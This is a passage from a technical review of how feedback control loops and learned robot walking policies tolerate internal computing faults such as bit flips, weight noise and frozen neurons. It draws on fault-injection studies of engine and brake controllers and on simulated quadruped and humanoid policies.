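Standard training does include one internal disturbance. In PPO, the network computes an average action, and the training program adds random noise to it before the robot acts, to explore which actions earn more reward. The plant therefore receives a slightly wrong command at every step, as it would from a faulty output register. A policy that let the robot fall over whenever its output was slightly off would earn a low reward.

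Several experiments support this counterargument. *Qualitative Differences Between Evolutionary Strategies and Reinforcement Learning Methods for Control* (2022) added noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 to the actions of simulated robots while an evolution strategy trained their policies. The resulting policies coped with that kind of noise. Compared with policies trained without noise, they also performed better on a hopping robot and a humanoid, and equally well on a two-legged walker. *Learning Whole-body Motor Skills for Humanoids* (2020) reports a balancing policy that tolerated action noise with a standard deviation of 0.1. *Action Robust Reinforcement Learning and Applications in Continuous Control* (2019) trained policies while an adversary sometimes replaced or altered their actions, and these policies also coped better with two environmental disturbances, sudden forces and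 unexpected changes in mass.

The protection is limited even at the output. In *Learning a Structured Neural Network Policy for a Hopping Task* (2017), every policy performed worse as action noise grew, and the PPO policy, despite its noisy training, usually did slightly worse than the other networks. More training noise can also hurt performance. When the 2022 study used an initial standard deviation near 1, which is common for PPO policies, the evolution strategy performed significantly worse on all three robots.

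Exploration noise also enters after the last layer, so it does not directly favor lower sensitivity in earlier layers. In the one-variable example, adding random noise directly to *u* leaves the best gain at 0.5, and reward still does not depend on *g*. The two ReLU networks issue the same command before the noise is added, so the noise affects them equally. Like the random action noise in standard robustness tests, exploration noise poorly represents the errors that a corrupted weight causes.

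Maximum-entropy reinforcement learning rewards a policy for keeping its actions random as well as for doing the task. *Maximum Entropy RL (Provably) Solves Some Robust RL Problems* (2021) proves that such training guarantees robustness to certain changes in the reward function. *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) cites earlier work that links it to flat optima, where small changes in the weights reduce reward only slightly. If that link holds widely, training a policy to act randomly could indirectly help it tolerate some errors inside the network.

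A proof by Lee and Yoon, which *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) restates, relates the two kinds of tolerance. Suppose reward barely falls for any change in the weights up to size *E*. It then barely falls for errors in the action up to some size *D*, where, for small changes,

*D* ≤ ‖*J*‖·*E*

The matrix *J* gives the change in the action per unit change in the weights, so it is the internal sensitivity at the weights. Tolerance of weight errors therefore implies some tolerance of action errors, but tolerance of action errors is much weaker evidence of tolerance of weight errors. A policy known to tolerate action errors up to 0.1 should tolerate weight errors up to about 0.1 when ‖*J*‖ is 1, but only 0.01 when ‖*J*‖ is 10. Exploration noise tests *D* but provides no information about *J*.

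### Weak feedback behind stiff joints

A low feedback gain makes internal errors worse. In the one-variable example with *g* = 1, an internal offset of 0.1 causes a resting error of 0.2 when *k* is 0.5 and 1 when *k* is 0.1. A low gain also makes pushes more harmful, so a push test should reveal it. In a robot with a separate joint controller, however, the test may measure the joints' stiffness instead of the policy's feedback.

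Suppose a joint controller closes a fraction *s* of the gap between the robot's position and a target *r* at each step:

*x*′ = *x* − *s*(*x* − *r*) + *w*

Let the policy set *r* = −*kx* + *gb*, where *b* is a constant internal error. For a constant push *w*, the robot rests at

*x* = *w*/(*s*(1 + *k*)) + *gb*/(1 + *k*)

Stiffness appears only in the first term. If the policy ignores its sensors (*k* = 0), a push of 0.1 moves the robot by 1 when *s* is 0.1, but by only 0.2 when *s* is 0.5. An internal offset of 0.1 moves the robot by 0.1*g* at either value of *s*.

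Walking is weak evidence that a learned policy is correcting its errors, because some policies can walk with very little feedback. *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware* (2026) describes a recurrent policy for the Mini Pupper 2, a small four-legged robot. The real robot's joint-velocity readings had noise with a standard deviation of 3.17 radians per second, so the researchers set the velocity and motor-effort readings to zero and ran the policy open-loop. The robot still walked in roughly the commanded direction, but it veered slightly clockwise, which the researchers attributed to uneven hips and noisy rotation readings.

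Weak feedback can also be the best choice. *Stochastic Optimal Feedforward-Feedback Control for Partially Observable Sensorimotor Systems* (Berret and Jean, 2026) models a human forearm that two opposing muscles hold in an unstable position. Tensing both muscles stiffens the joint without sensory feedback, but takes effort. For different sensory delays, the study computed the control strategy that best balanced effort against position error. As the delay grew, the optimal strategy used more stiffness and less feedback, because late corrections are less useful. Reward-based training with delayed sensors faces the same trade-off, so it may produce a low *k* even when training works correctly.

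Joint controllers might also reduce sensitivity by simplifying the mapping the network has to learn. *Learning Task-Agnostic Action Spaces for Movement Optimization* (2020) argues that when a low-level controller handles small corrections, the policy's commands need to change less with the robot's state. This simpler mapping should make changes in the network's weights less harmful. In the paper's plots of reward against random weight changes, adding such a controller made less difference for PPO policies than it did in the tests on planned movements.

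### Persistent faults and standing errors

An error's effect on a single command can be a poor guide to its effect when it lasts. With *k* = 0.1, a constant error *d* in the one-variable policy's position reading changes any single command by only a tenth of *d*, yet the robot ends up off target by the whole of *d*. *Imitation Policies Learn a Proprioceptive Anchor* (2026) reports a similar result for robot policies that learn by copying demonstrations. Some of them barely reacted to an offset in their position readings when researchers tested one output at a time. None of these stayed robust in closed loop under a lasting offset of 10 millimetres, and the type of policy that looked most robust in the one-output test was the most fragile in closed loop. The study tested faulty sensor readings, but one-output tests of a wrong activation or weight can mislead in the same way.

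Integral action would remove many constant errors, but an ordinary learned policy has no built-in integrator and often leaves a constant error even on perfect hardware. *Steady-State Error Compensation in Reference Tracking and Disturbance Rejection Problems* (Weber, Schenke and Wallscheid, 2022) attributes this error to the network's imperfect approximation of the ideal policy and to limited training time. In its two electrical-power simulations, adding a form of integral action to a learned controller reduced the error by up to 52 percent.

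According to *Steady-State Error Compensation for Reinforcement Learning with Quadratic Rewards* (2024), rewards that deduct the square of the error can leave a notable standing error. An error of 0.1 is penalized only a hundredth as much as an error of 1, so removing it improves the reward very little. The paper reduces the standing error by adding an integral term. *Physical AI* (2026), a survey, notes that how much a standing error matters depends on the task. A walking robot that leans by half a degree may work well, but a surgical robot with the same error may not.

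Bloor, Ahmed and colleagues (2024), in *Control-Informed Reinforcement Learning for Chemical Processes*, tested what a classical control structure can add to reinforcement learning. They simulated a tank in which substance A turns into the desired product B, which then turns into C. The controller adjusts the cooling temperature and the inflow to keep the concentration of B and the volume at their targets. The pure reinforcement learning version used a network with three layers of 128 units to compute both commands directly. The other version used a network with three layers of 16 units to set the gains of two PID controllers, which computed the commands from proportional, integral and derivative terms. The researchers trained both versions with particle swarm optimization, a search method that moves a group of candidate policies toward the best ones found so far. They also tuned a PID controller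 with fixed gains.

| Test (scores closer to zero are better) | Pure reinforcement learning | Network with PID layer | Fixed PID |
|---|---|---|---|
| New targets, one outside the training range | −2.08 | −1.33 | −1.77 |
| Unmeasured rise in the concentration of A in the feed | −1.76 | −1.38 | Not reported |
| Target near the highest achievable concentration | Not reported | −4.04 | −6.81 |

In the feed test, the pure network missed its target both before and after the disturbance. Bloor and colleagues describe its policy as a compromise across the feed conditions in its training. The PID layer, by contrast, could respond to the measured error. In the last test, the plant responded so differently that the gains were wrong, and both PID-based controllers became unstable. After further training that included this region, the network learned to lower its gain and scored −2.07.

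The tests disturbed only the plant, but the structure should also change the effect of an error inside the controller. The PID layer computes each change in the command from the target error and its recent changes, multiplied by gains from the network. When the target error stays at zero, the command stops changing whatever the gains are. A wrong activation in the network therefore changes how strongly the loop responds but not where it settles, as long as the loop remains stable. In the pure network, the same error shifts the command directly. Badly wrong gains can still destabilize the loop, as in the last test, and an error in the PID layer's own calculation of the target error would still leave an offset.

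Nakamura-Zimmerer, Gong and Kang (2021), in *Neural network optimal feedback control with enhanced closed loop stability*, trained networks to imitate optimal controllers and found that some with high test accuracy still failed to stabilize a simulated plant. With a plain network, the target state may not even be a resting point. To fix this, they subtract the network's output at the target state from its output at the current state and add the result to a conventional linear controller. The two network outputs cancel at the target, so it remains a resting point. The proof holds for any weights, which should include corrupted ones if the controller computes both outputs with the same damaged weights. However, this design does not ensure that the robot returns to the target, and it gives no protection if a transient fault affects only one of the two computations.

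### Recurrent memory and shifts caused by noise

In a recurrent network, an error can persist in memory after its cause has gone. Eckstein and Srinivasan (2026), in *Paradoxical noise preference in RNNs*, studied networks in which each unit keeps 80 percent of its old value at every step and gets the rest from a nonlinear function of the inputs and the other units' values. Without connections between units, a one-off error would shrink to about a tenth of its size in ten steps. But the network remembers by using these connections to sustain values, and they can also sustain an error.

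Whether the network can later correct its memory depends on its inputs. Two of the networks that Eckstein and Srinivasan studied illustrate this. One steers a particle through a maze and receives the particle's current position at every step, so it has the information to correct a corrupted memory. The other estimates a particle's position from its speed and direction alone, so if a flipped bit shifted the stored estimate, no later input would reveal the error. Eckstein and Srinivasan did not test flipped bits. They studied random noise added at every step and found that even noise that averages to zero can produce a constant offset.

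The bend in the nonlinear function turns zero-mean noise into an offset. If a ReLU unit's input averages zero and has noise of standard deviation σ, the function cuts off the negative half and passes the positive half, so the unit's average output is about 0.4σ instead of zero. In a control loop, this offset acts like *b* in the one-variable example and makes the plant settle in the wrong place.

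Networks trained with this noise learn to compensate for the offset. When Eckstein and Srinivasan removed the noise, the networks kept compensating and performed worse. They usually performed best at a noise level close to the one used in training. The maze network, which works in a closed loop and has to counter random disturbances to the particle's velocity, showed the same effect, as did a simple network without memory. Networks trained with noise added after the nonlinear function performed best without noise.

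The difference arises because a unit near the bend of its nonlinear function blocks part of the noise that enters before the function, so training tends to move units there. All these networks learned from correct answers instead of rewards, so the size of the effect in a learned walking policy is unknown. The mechanism depends on the nonlinear function, so it could appear in such a policy too. If it does, hardware with less noise than in training can also disturb the policy.

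### States outside the training data

Internal errors can carry a robot into states that its policy was not trained on. In the one-variable example, pushes alone give *x* a standard deviation of 0.12, so training rarely includes distances beyond about 0.35. With internal errors and *g* = 10, the standard deviation is 1.16. The example assumes that the policy stays linear at any distance, which is not guaranteed for a neural network.

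*Learning agile and dynamic motor skills for legged robots* (2019) found that policies for the four-legged robot ANYmal with different activation functions could perform alike in simulation and very differently on the real robot. The researchers suspect that ReLU, which has no upper limit, lets the network issue extremely large commands in states it did not visit during training. They chose tanh, which is bounded and produced less aggressive movements after a disturbance. Bounded functions should also limit the effect of a single wrong activation, although a wrong output weight can still multiply that activation by any amount.

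A hard push can also take a robot outside its training data, so this mechanism is not specific to internal errors. But training usually includes pushes and recovery from them, and a corrupted weight may lead the robot into different states.

### Fragile controllers in classical design

Classical design methods do not guarantee low internal sensitivity either. In 1997 Keel and Bhattacharyya showed that controllers from several leading methods of optimal and robust design can be *fragile*, meaning that a small change in the controller's own parameters makes the loop unstable. Some of these methods are designed to protect against errors in the plant model, but they assume that engineers will implement the controller exactly.

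The one-variable robot's loop is stable for any *k* between 0 and 2. If the reward deducts *x*² + 100*u*², a heavy penalty on commands, the optimal gain is about 0.095. An error of −0.1 in the stored gain then makes it slightly negative, and *x* grows without limit. A gain of 1 would tolerate any error smaller than 1, but it earns less reward.

Control engineers responded with methods for *non-fragile* design. *Fragility Analysis of Data-Driven Feedback Gains* (Li, Shakouri and Camlibel, 2025) describes several. One study of an industrial process reshaped the loop's frequency response to reduce fragility caused by a limited number of bits. Other methods restrict the controller to a fixed, simpler structure, or choose parameters so that small changes have little effect on the loop's stability. Designers can therefore avoid fragility in many cases, but only if they include controller errors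 in the design problem.

Li and colleagues extend the question to controllers designed directly from recorded data, without first building a model of the plant. Noisy data are consistent with many possible plants, so a cautious designer looks for a gain that stabilizes all of them. If the plant is known exactly, any gain that stabilizes it can tolerate some error. With noisy data, a gain may stabilize every possible plant and yet have no margin, so an arbitrarily small error destabilizes some of them. They call this *extreme fragility*, and give exact conditions for when it occurs and a method for finding the least fragile gain. Their theory covers linear plants with a single matrix of gains. Even for these plants, computing the exact margin is hard when there are several inputs and outputs, and a neural policy is far more complicated.

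A related weakness affects linear quadratic Gaussian (LQG) controllers, which minimize a weighted sum of squared errors and squared commands when the sensors are noisy and show only part of the plant's state. Doyle showed by example that such a controller can be optimal for its model and still fail if the real plant differs only slightly. *The Fragility of Learning LQG Controllers* (Lee, Tsiamis and colleagues, 2026) proves a lower limit on how far any controller learned from a fixed set of recorded data will fall short of the best one. The limit is high when small errors in the model greatly worsen control and the data reveal little about those errors. Learning to control several classic fragile systems, including a variant of Doyle's example, therefore takes very large amounts of data. Giving the policy a history of past measurements, a common remedy in reinforcement learning, does not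 remove the limit.

That paper is about errors in the plant model, but some of these errors have exactly the same effect on stability as a fault inside the controller. In a loop with a single command, stability depends on the product of the plant's gain and the controller's gain. If the loop becomes unstable when the plant responds one percent more strongly than expected, it also becomes unstable when a faulty output weight makes every command one percent too large.

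## Fault experiments on classical controllers

Around 2001, engineers began to test whether feedback corrects a controller's own computing errors. The usual protection against a faulty computer is to run several and compare their results. Aircraft makers can afford this, but it is often too expensive for car makers. If feedback corrected most wrong commands, one cheap computer might be enough.

### Three ways for a controller to fail

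Cunha, Maia and colleagues (2001), in *A Study of Failure Models in Feedback Control Systems*, asked directly whether feedback's resilience to outside disturbances extends to faults in the controller. They injected faults into a computer that was balancing an inverted pendulum, a rod that falls over unless the controller keeps moving its base. They compared three *failure models*, which are descriptions of what a faulty computer is allowed to do:

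- **Arbitrary failure:** it may send any output at all.
- **Fail-silent:** it sends either the correct output or nothing.
- **Fail-bounded:** it may send a wrong output, but only within a set distance of the correct one.

A fail-silent computer is expensive because it has to detect every error. A fail-bounded computer can let small errors through for the feedback loop to correct.

The study judged the models by the quality of the resulting control. *On Impact and Tolerance of Data Errors with Varied Duration in Microprocessors* (Askerdal, 2003) cites it as evidence that many data errors have only a limited effect on control. But according to a follow-up to the study, *On the Use of Disaster Prediction for Failure-Tolerance in Feedback Control Systems* (2002), some controller failures are too large or last too long for the feedback loop to tolerate. The follow-up proposes a program that predicts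 how the plant will behave under the failed controller and starts a recovery only when feedback will no longer be enough.

### Bit flips in an engine controller

Vinter, Aidemark and colleagues (2001), in *Reducing Critical Failures for Control Algorithms Using Executable Assertions*, recorded what happened after each of 9,290 bit flips. Their proportional-integral controller held an engine at a target speed by setting the throttle angle between 0 and 70 degrees. It ran on Thor, a processor designed for spacecraft, while a workstation simulated the engine. Each run lasted ten seconds, or 650 control steps. Halfway through, the target jumped from 2,000 to 3,000 revolutions per minute (rpm), and the load on the engine varied as it would on a hilly road.

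In each run, the researchers flipped one randomly chosen bit in the processor's registers or in its cache, a small, fast memory for data in current use.

| Outcome | Flips |
|---|---|
| No wrong output | 6,863 |
| Detected by the processor's built-in checks | 1,961 |
| Throttle command off by less than 0.1 degrees | 329 |
| Off by more than 0.1 degrees for one step, then converging | 87 |
| Off by more than 0.1 degrees for several steps, then converging | 39 |
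| Stuck fully open or fully closed until the end of the run | 11 |

Of the 466 wrong outputs that escaped detection, 416 (89 percent) had little or no effect on the engine, and the other 50 were severe.

Feedback does not account for all the harmless flips. Most of the 6,863 flips in the top row hit values that the program later overwrote, so the loop had nothing to correct. In another 329 cases, the throttle command was only slightly wrong. Of the wrong outputs, 89 percent did little harm, but the researchers did not repeat the flips with the feedback disconnected, so the share that feedback corrected is unknown.

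Bit flips in the cache caused 49 of the 50 severe cases, and most of these flips hit the part that held the integrator's sum. The controller handled the changes in engine load without trouble, but a single wrong bit in its memory could hold the throttle wide open.

### How one flip locks the throttle

At each step the controller computes

*e* = *r* − *y*

*u* = *K*ₚ*e* + *x*

and then updates its stored sum:

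*x* ← *x* + *TK*ᵢ*e*

Here *r* is the target speed, *y* the measured speed, *u* the throttle angle before the 0-to-70-degree limit, *x* the integrator's sum and *T* the length of a step. Suppose the engine is running steadily at its target speed. The error *e* is then zero, and a sum of 10 holds the throttle at 10 degrees.

If a flip changes the finished command *u* from 10 to 69, the throttle receives the wrong command for one step of 15.4 milliseconds. At the next step, the controller recomputes *u* from a sum that is still 10, which corrects the command and leaves only a slight rise in engine speed.

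If the flip changes *x* from 10 to 69 instead, the throttle receives the same wrong command, but the next step also starts from 69. The update rule lowers *x* only when *e* is negative, so the engine has to run too fast before *x* can start to recover. In a run where Vinter and colleagues observed such a jump, the output took about a second, or some 65 steps, to settle.

The controller takes longer to recover when a bit flip changes the sum by a larger amount. In 32-bit floating-point format, flipping one exponent bit can turn 10 into 2,560. In a later version of this controller, the integral gain limits the sum's change to 76 degrees per second, even when the speed is off by 10,000 rpm. At that rate, the sum would take more than half a minute to fall from 2,560 back to 70 degrees.

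Flipping a higher exponent bit turns 10 into about 1.8 × 10²⁰. Neighbouring numbers of that size in this format are more than 10¹³ apart, so subtracting a fraction of a degree at each step doesn't change the stored number, and the throttle stays open until something resets the sum. The guarantee that a one-off error fades doesn't apply here, because it assumes a linear loop with exact arithmetic, whereas the throttle has a limit and the computer rounds.

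The controller's anti-windup did not prevent this because it only pauses the integrator while the throttle is at its limit. Pausing stops the integrator's sum from growing but does not shrink a sum that is already far too large.

### Range checks and the error they missed

The sum in this controller represents a throttle angle, so a value outside 0 to 70 degrees must be wrong. Vinter and colleagues therefore added two checks. Before using the sum, the modified program tests whether it lies in that range. If it does, the program saves a copy, and if it doesn't, the program restores the copy from the previous step. The program also checks the finished command. If the command fails the check, the program sends the previous command again and restores the sum that goes with it.

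The researchers call this *best effort recovery* because the restored value is one step old and therefore slightly wrong. The control loop can correct such a small error.

They then injected 2,372 flips into the modified controller and found 124 undetected wrong outputs, four of them severe. The severe share of wrong outputs fell from 10.7 to 3.2 percent. Wrong outputs were about as common as before (5.2 percent of flips, compared with 5.0) because the checks mostly turned severe errors into minor ones.

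None of the 2,372 flips left the throttle stuck for the rest of the run. The count alone is weak evidence, since we would expect only about three such cases at the original rate. The result is more credible because the program now discards the very large sums that kept the throttle open.

The jump from 10 to 69 degrees still gets through, because 69 is a valid throttle angle. Askerdal gives a more alarming example of an error within the valid range. A driver turns the steering wheel 15 degrees to the right, a sign bit flips, and the computer reads 15 degrees to the left. The loop can remain mathematically stable while the car heads the wrong way. For systems like this, Askerdal proposes counting a failure when the plant strays too far from its target, or stays moderately far from it for too long, even if the loop remains stable.

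### Two copies of the sum

Detecting a wrong value that is still within the valid range requires something to compare it with. In *On the Design of Robust Integrators for Fail-Bounded Control Systems*, Vinter, Johansson and colleagues (2003) first identified which controller variables need such a check. The controller recomputes most variables from new measurements at each step. A derivative term uses the current and previous control errors, so one wrong error value disturbs it for at most two steps, in opposite directions. An integrator, however, computes each new sum from the previous one, so a wrong sum carries over into later steps.

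Their *robust integrator* therefore keeps two copies of the sum and updates them separately. If the copies disagree, as they would after a jump from 10 to 69 in one of them, the program restarts both from a value it saved earlier.

The researchers point out that keeping three copies and taking a majority vote would not protect against a bit flip in the winning value after the vote. All three copies would take their next value from it, so they would all be wrong in the same way and the next vote would show no disagreement.

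The researchers tested ordinary and robust integrators in a similar engine controller, with shorter runs of 1.5 seconds. They counted a failure whenever a wrong command kept the throttle at its limit for at least two steps.

| | Ordinary integrator | Robust integrator |
|---|---|---|
| Bits flipped | 5,063 | 4,183 |
| Wrong command held at the limit | 15 | 0 |
| Other wrong commands | 173 | 180 |
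| Largest speed deviation in those other cases | 1,152 rpm | 369 rpm |

At the ordinary integrator's failure rate, 4,183 flips would cause about 12 failures, so zero is unlikely to be luck. The protection added 20 percent to the controller's code and running time. It did not cover the constants, such as the integral gain. A flip in a constant can be permanent, and Vinter and colleagues suggest guarding constants with checksums or protected memory.

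*Reset-Driven Fault Tolerance* takes a more drastic approach to persistent errors. The computer resets itself in every control cycle, whether or not it has found an error, and rebuilds its code and data. The program keeps the controller's state in protected storage so that it survives each reset.

### Anti-windup as a repair mechanism

Gäfvert, Wittenmark and Askerdal (2003), in *On the Effect of Transient Data-Errors in Controller Implementations*, found a way to repair stored numbers without keeping copies, using anti-windup that feeds any excess command back into the controller. Unlike the engine controller's anti-windup, this kind actively pulls a corrupted sum back.

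It acts only when the requested command exceeds a limit, but many corrupted sums produce commands that the motor or brake could carry out. The researchers therefore set a tighter, artificial limit. For a simulated motor whose target position stays between −1 and 1, they calculated that normal operation never needs a command larger than 1.88. An older method that does not account for feedback gives a limit of 341, which would let almost any error through.

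They then added an error of 5 to the integrator's sum, which normally stays between −1 and 1. Without the artificial limit, the sum recovered slowly and the motor moved far from its target. With the limit and a fast anti-windup, the sum recovered within a few steps. For large errors, the motor's deviation also stopped growing with the size of the error.

However, anti-windup made errors in the command worse. If a bit flips in the command after the controller has computed it, the stored numbers are still correct. Anti-windup reacts as it would to a corrupted sum and changes those numbers, so the controller's memory is still wrong after the original error has gone. A slower anti-windup did less damage after command errors but took longer to clear a corrupted sum. A designer has to know which fault is more likely, or more harmful, before choosing the speed.

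Applying the correction to all the stored numbers worked better than applying it to the integrator alone, as many controllers do. The researchers also warn that sensor noise can push a healthy command past the artificial limit and trigger a false repair. The tests simulated a small linear system with one-off errors, but they show that anti-windup can clear a corrupted sum.

### Brakes, registers and lost programs

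Skarin, Sanfridson and Karlsson (2007), in *Impact of Soft Errors in a Brake-by-Wire System*, found that errors outside the integrator's sum also matter in a controller for electronic car brakes. They flipped bits in the processor's registers and main memory, choosing only bits that the program was about to use.

| | Registers | Main memory |
|---|---|---|
| Bits flipped | 3,149 | 2,831 |
| Undetected wrong outputs | 769 | 985 |
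| Dangerous outputs | 188 | 80 |

A wrong output was dangerous in 24 percent of the register cases but only 8 percent of the main-memory cases, so flips in memory chips are not always the most dangerous. The engine's sum was vulnerable because the controller reused it at every step, and a controller can reuse a number this way wherever the processor stores it.

Registers also hold values the processor needs to run a program, such as the *stack pointer*, the address where the program keeps its working data. If the stack pointer is wrong, the program may read the wrong numbers, and a model that adds an error to the command or the sum no longer describes what happens. *Software Mechanisms for Tolerating Soft Errors in an Automotive Brake-Controller* (Skarin and Karlsson, 2009) found that a large proportion of the critical failures came from either the stack pointer or the integrator's sum.

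They added a check for each. The brake controller's inputs have known limits, so its sum can change by only so much in one step. If it changes by more, the program restores an earlier value. This rate check can catch a large jump within the valid range, which the engine controller's range check missed. The program also keeps a copy of the stack pointer and restarts if the pointer and its copy differ. Before building these checks, the researchers tested a model of them with software that searches through possible sequences of events, and found a flaw in an early version of the integrator's recovery.

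To test the finished program, they injected every possible single bit flip into the registers and data it used during three selected control cycles. Critical failures, such as a locked wheel or a long loss of braking, fell from about 1,000 in 88,000 flips to 39 in 93,000, or from 1.2 percent to 0.04 percent. Flips in the program counter, the register that holds the address of the next instruction, caused 36 of the remaining 39. A further 56 percent of flips produced wrong brake commands that did not noticeably affect braking.

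In a companion study, *Evaluation of Low-Cost Detection and Recovery of Soft Errors*, Skarin and Karlsson (2009) found only three critical failures in roughly 60,000 bit flips. Of the errors detected, the added software caught just 8.5 percent and the processor's built-in checks caught the rest. A few well-chosen checks can evidently prevent most critical failures without responding to the many errors that feedback can handle.

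Skarin and Karlsson caution that their numbers may not fully apply to real radiation, because they flipped only one bit at a time and could not reach some internal circuits that a particle might upset. They also warn that small changes to a program can alter how many errors its checks catch.

### From small controllers to neural policies

*On the Effects of Soft Errors in Embedded Control Systems* (2005), Vinter's doctoral thesis, reports the same general pattern for both a combustion engine and a jet engine. Most bit flips had little or no effect, and the critical failures came mostly from flips in the stored state. Together with the brake and pendulum work, these results are good evidence that feedback controllers often tolerate their own computing errors, particularly errors that last for a single step, but that a controller can reject ordinary disturbances and still fail after one flipped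 bit.

None of these experiments ranked several controllers under both kinds of disturbance, so they can't settle whether the two kinds of tolerance go together.

The percentages are a poor guide to neural policies because they depend on what is in memory. In the engine experiment, 72 percent of flips in the cache hit values that the program later overwrote, but a neural policy's program never overwrites the weights, so a flip in a weight persists from one step to the next. Many of these flips may still be harmless because they change the weight only slightly. The percentages also differ between the two brake controller studies, which used the same type of microcontroller but chose their flips differently. Dangerous failures made up 4.5 percent of all flips in the 2007 study and 1.2 percent in the later one.

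The protections don't transfer directly to neural networks either. Storing a second copy of one sum takes little memory, but a second copy of a network with millions of weights doubles the memory it needs. The range check worked because a throttle cannot open beyond 70 degrees. A hidden activation has no such physical limit, so a designer has to estimate its normal range by observing the network when it has no faults, as later fault detectors for neural networks do.

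## Simulation experiments on walking robots

We found no study that ranks several walking policies by their tolerance of both pushes and hardware-style computing errors, though one may exist. In the studies below, researchers disturbed the weights and activations of simulated walkers in ways other than flipping bits. Some also tested the same walkers against pushes, bumps, slippery ground or noisy sensors.

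### Frozen neurons in a quadruped

*Neural dynamics of robust legged robots* (2024) comes closest to this report's question because it combines pushes with faults inside the network. It uses PPO to train policies for a simulated ANYmal. Every 20 milliseconds, a policy takes in 176 numbers, 140 of which describe the terrain, and outputs twelve motor torques. Since the policy sets the torques directly, no separate joint controller helps absorb a push. The network includes a 128-unit LSTM, a common type of recurrent network. Each unit carries two numbers from one step to the next: a *cell state*, which serves as longer-term memory, and a *hidden state*, which is also the unit's output.

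The researchers trained four versions of the policy and shoved each walking robot sideways for 80 milliseconds with a force of 3.5 times its weight. The version trained on rough terrain with random pushes recovered 54.1 percent of the time, averaged over different moments in the stride, while the one trained on rough terrain alone recovered 3.6 percent. The two versions trained on flat ground, with and without pushes, never recovered. The training pushes were weak, at most 0.24 times the robot's weight along each axis, and the researchers think the robots learned to recover mainly by losing their balance on rough ground. Glossop and colleagues likewise found that adding random disturbances during training rarely helped their pole-balancing policies.

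The researchers then froze selected numbers in the best policy, starting with the inputs. They held each number at its average value from normal walking for the whole trial and repeated the 3.5-weight push at the start of the stride, when the intact policy almost always recovers. A frozen number is a persistent fault, like a register that no longer updates.

| Input held fixed | Effect on normal walking | Recovery from the push |
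|---|---|---|
| None | None | 100% |
| Pitch rate | None visible | 99% |
| Forward velocity | Walks faster | 78% |
| Vertical velocity | None visible | 75% |
| Roll angle | None visible | 55% |
| Roll rate | None visible | 12% |
| Sideways velocity | Slips sideways more | 0% |

With the roll rate frozen, the robot lost nearly all its ability to recover, but it walked as before, so just watching it walk would not have revealed the fault.

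A frozen input could also come from a broken sensor, and the policy cannot distinguish the two causes. Faults deeper in the network are clearly internal. The robot recovers by swinging its right hind leg far out to the side, so the researchers used the network's gradients to find the hidden states that contributed most to that movement. Freezing four of these states reduced recovery to 42 percent.

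To find the important cell states, they ran 400 parallel trials, each of which froze eight cell states at random, then eight more at a time until all 128 were frozen. Comparing trials with and without each cell state frozen pointed to seven that mattered most. Freezing only those seven cut recovery from 100 percent to 3 percent. Random freezing reduced recovery that much only when nearly all 128 were frozen. Tests that inject faults at random could therefore give a reassuring average but miss the few places where a fault is disastrous.

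Ordinary walking depended on much less of the network. With every recurrent value frozen, the robot still walked, but at 1.6 metres per second instead of 2.0. An internal fault can evidently remove a policy's ability to reject disturbances while leaving its gait mostly intact.

The researchers report the freezing tests only for the most push-resistant policy, so these experiments don't show whether the policies that handle pushes best also handle internal faults best. Freezing a signal at its average value is also a fairly mild fault, because the value stays within the normal range, while a flipped exponent bit may push it outside that range. Noise can also do more harm than a missing signal. In *Reinforcement Learning on Cost-Constrained Quadrupedal Hardware*, joint readings with noise above about 0.2 radians disturbed the gait more than having no joint readings.

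Redundancy can make a network less dependent on a few units. *Efficient and robust control with spikes that constrain free energy* (2026) describes a controller for a simulated drone swarm that spreads each signal over a population of spiking neurons, which communicate in brief pulses. The test added voltage noise, then changed connection weights by up to 10 percent, then silenced a quarter of the neurons. The drones tracked their targets less accurately but kept following them. This suggests that the ANYmal policy's dependence on seven memory values is avoidable, although the evidence comes from drones rather than walking robots.

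### A one-off error that shifts the gait

The ANYmal researchers also gave the recurrent values a single small nudge during undisturbed walking in each of three trials. The robot kept walking in all three. During steady walking, the recurrent values trace a closed curve once per stride. A nudge at right angles to this curve faded, and a nudge in a direction in which the values vary little during walking had almost no effect. A nudge along the curve moved the robot to a different point in its stride, and this shift persisted.

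The linear argument that one-off errors fade assumes that the loop settles at a fixed point. Walking is a repeating motion, and unless something outside the loop sets the rhythm, a gait that runs slightly early is as stable as one that runs on time. Such timing errors have an eigenvalue of exactly 1, so they neither grow nor shrink. Kyon's gait phase behaves similarly when a wrong output moves it ahead.

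A shifted gait is harmless on open ground, but it could matter where steps must be precisely timed, as on stepping stones, or when a push arrives at a bad moment. The best ANYmal policy recovered from 98 percent of pushes at the start of the stride but only 5 percent of pushes 200 milliseconds later. If pushes arrive at random times, though, a shift is as likely to help as to hurt.

### Noise in the weights of a humanoid

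*Modeling and Understanding Neural Weights of Humanoid Policies with Diffusion* (Cheng, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) has the clearest measurements of how much error in its network weights a walking policy tolerates. The researchers used PPO to train thousands of policies for the Unitree G1, a humanoid with 29 powered joints. Each policy learned either to walk, to dance or to do a spinning kick. The networks are small, with two hidden layers of 128 units and 33,000 to 40,000 weights.

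The researchers added random noise to every weight of 100 networks per skill. They scaled the noise in each layer to a fraction σ of the standard deviation of that layer's weights, so rescaling one layer relative to another would not change the result. They measured how often the simulated robots completed their task.

| Weight noise σ | Walking | Dancing | Spin kick |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 99.9% | 99.8% | 99.7% |
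| 0.01 | 99.9% | 99.7% | 99.7% |
| 0.05 | 99.8% | 99.0% | 98.4% |
| 0.10 | 95.9% | 62.9% | 65.0% |

Noise of 0.05 did little harm to any of the skills, but doubling it to 0.1 raised the failure rate for dancing from 1 percent to 37 percent. One possible reason is that feedback corrects the errors caused by the noise until some of them push the robot past the point where it can recover, as in the toppling model with a limited motor.

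Tolerance therefore depends on the task as well as the training method. The walking and dancing policies share the same robot, the same training algorithm and almost the same architecture, yet at σ = 0.10 the dancing policies failed about nine times as often. Dancing and kicking leave less room for error and require the robot to follow a reference movement to its end. Testing a walking policy with weight noise therefore does little to predict how well the same robot will tolerate that noise during more athletic movements.

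Some real hardware produces errors of about this size. On the 64-core analogue chip, weight errors range from 1.4 to 12 percent of the largest weight in a column. If the largest weight is about three times the spread, the errors would be between 0.04 and 0.36 of the spread, a range that includes the level at which the dancing and kicking policies began to fail. This conversion is rough, and the chip's errors depend on the size of each weight.

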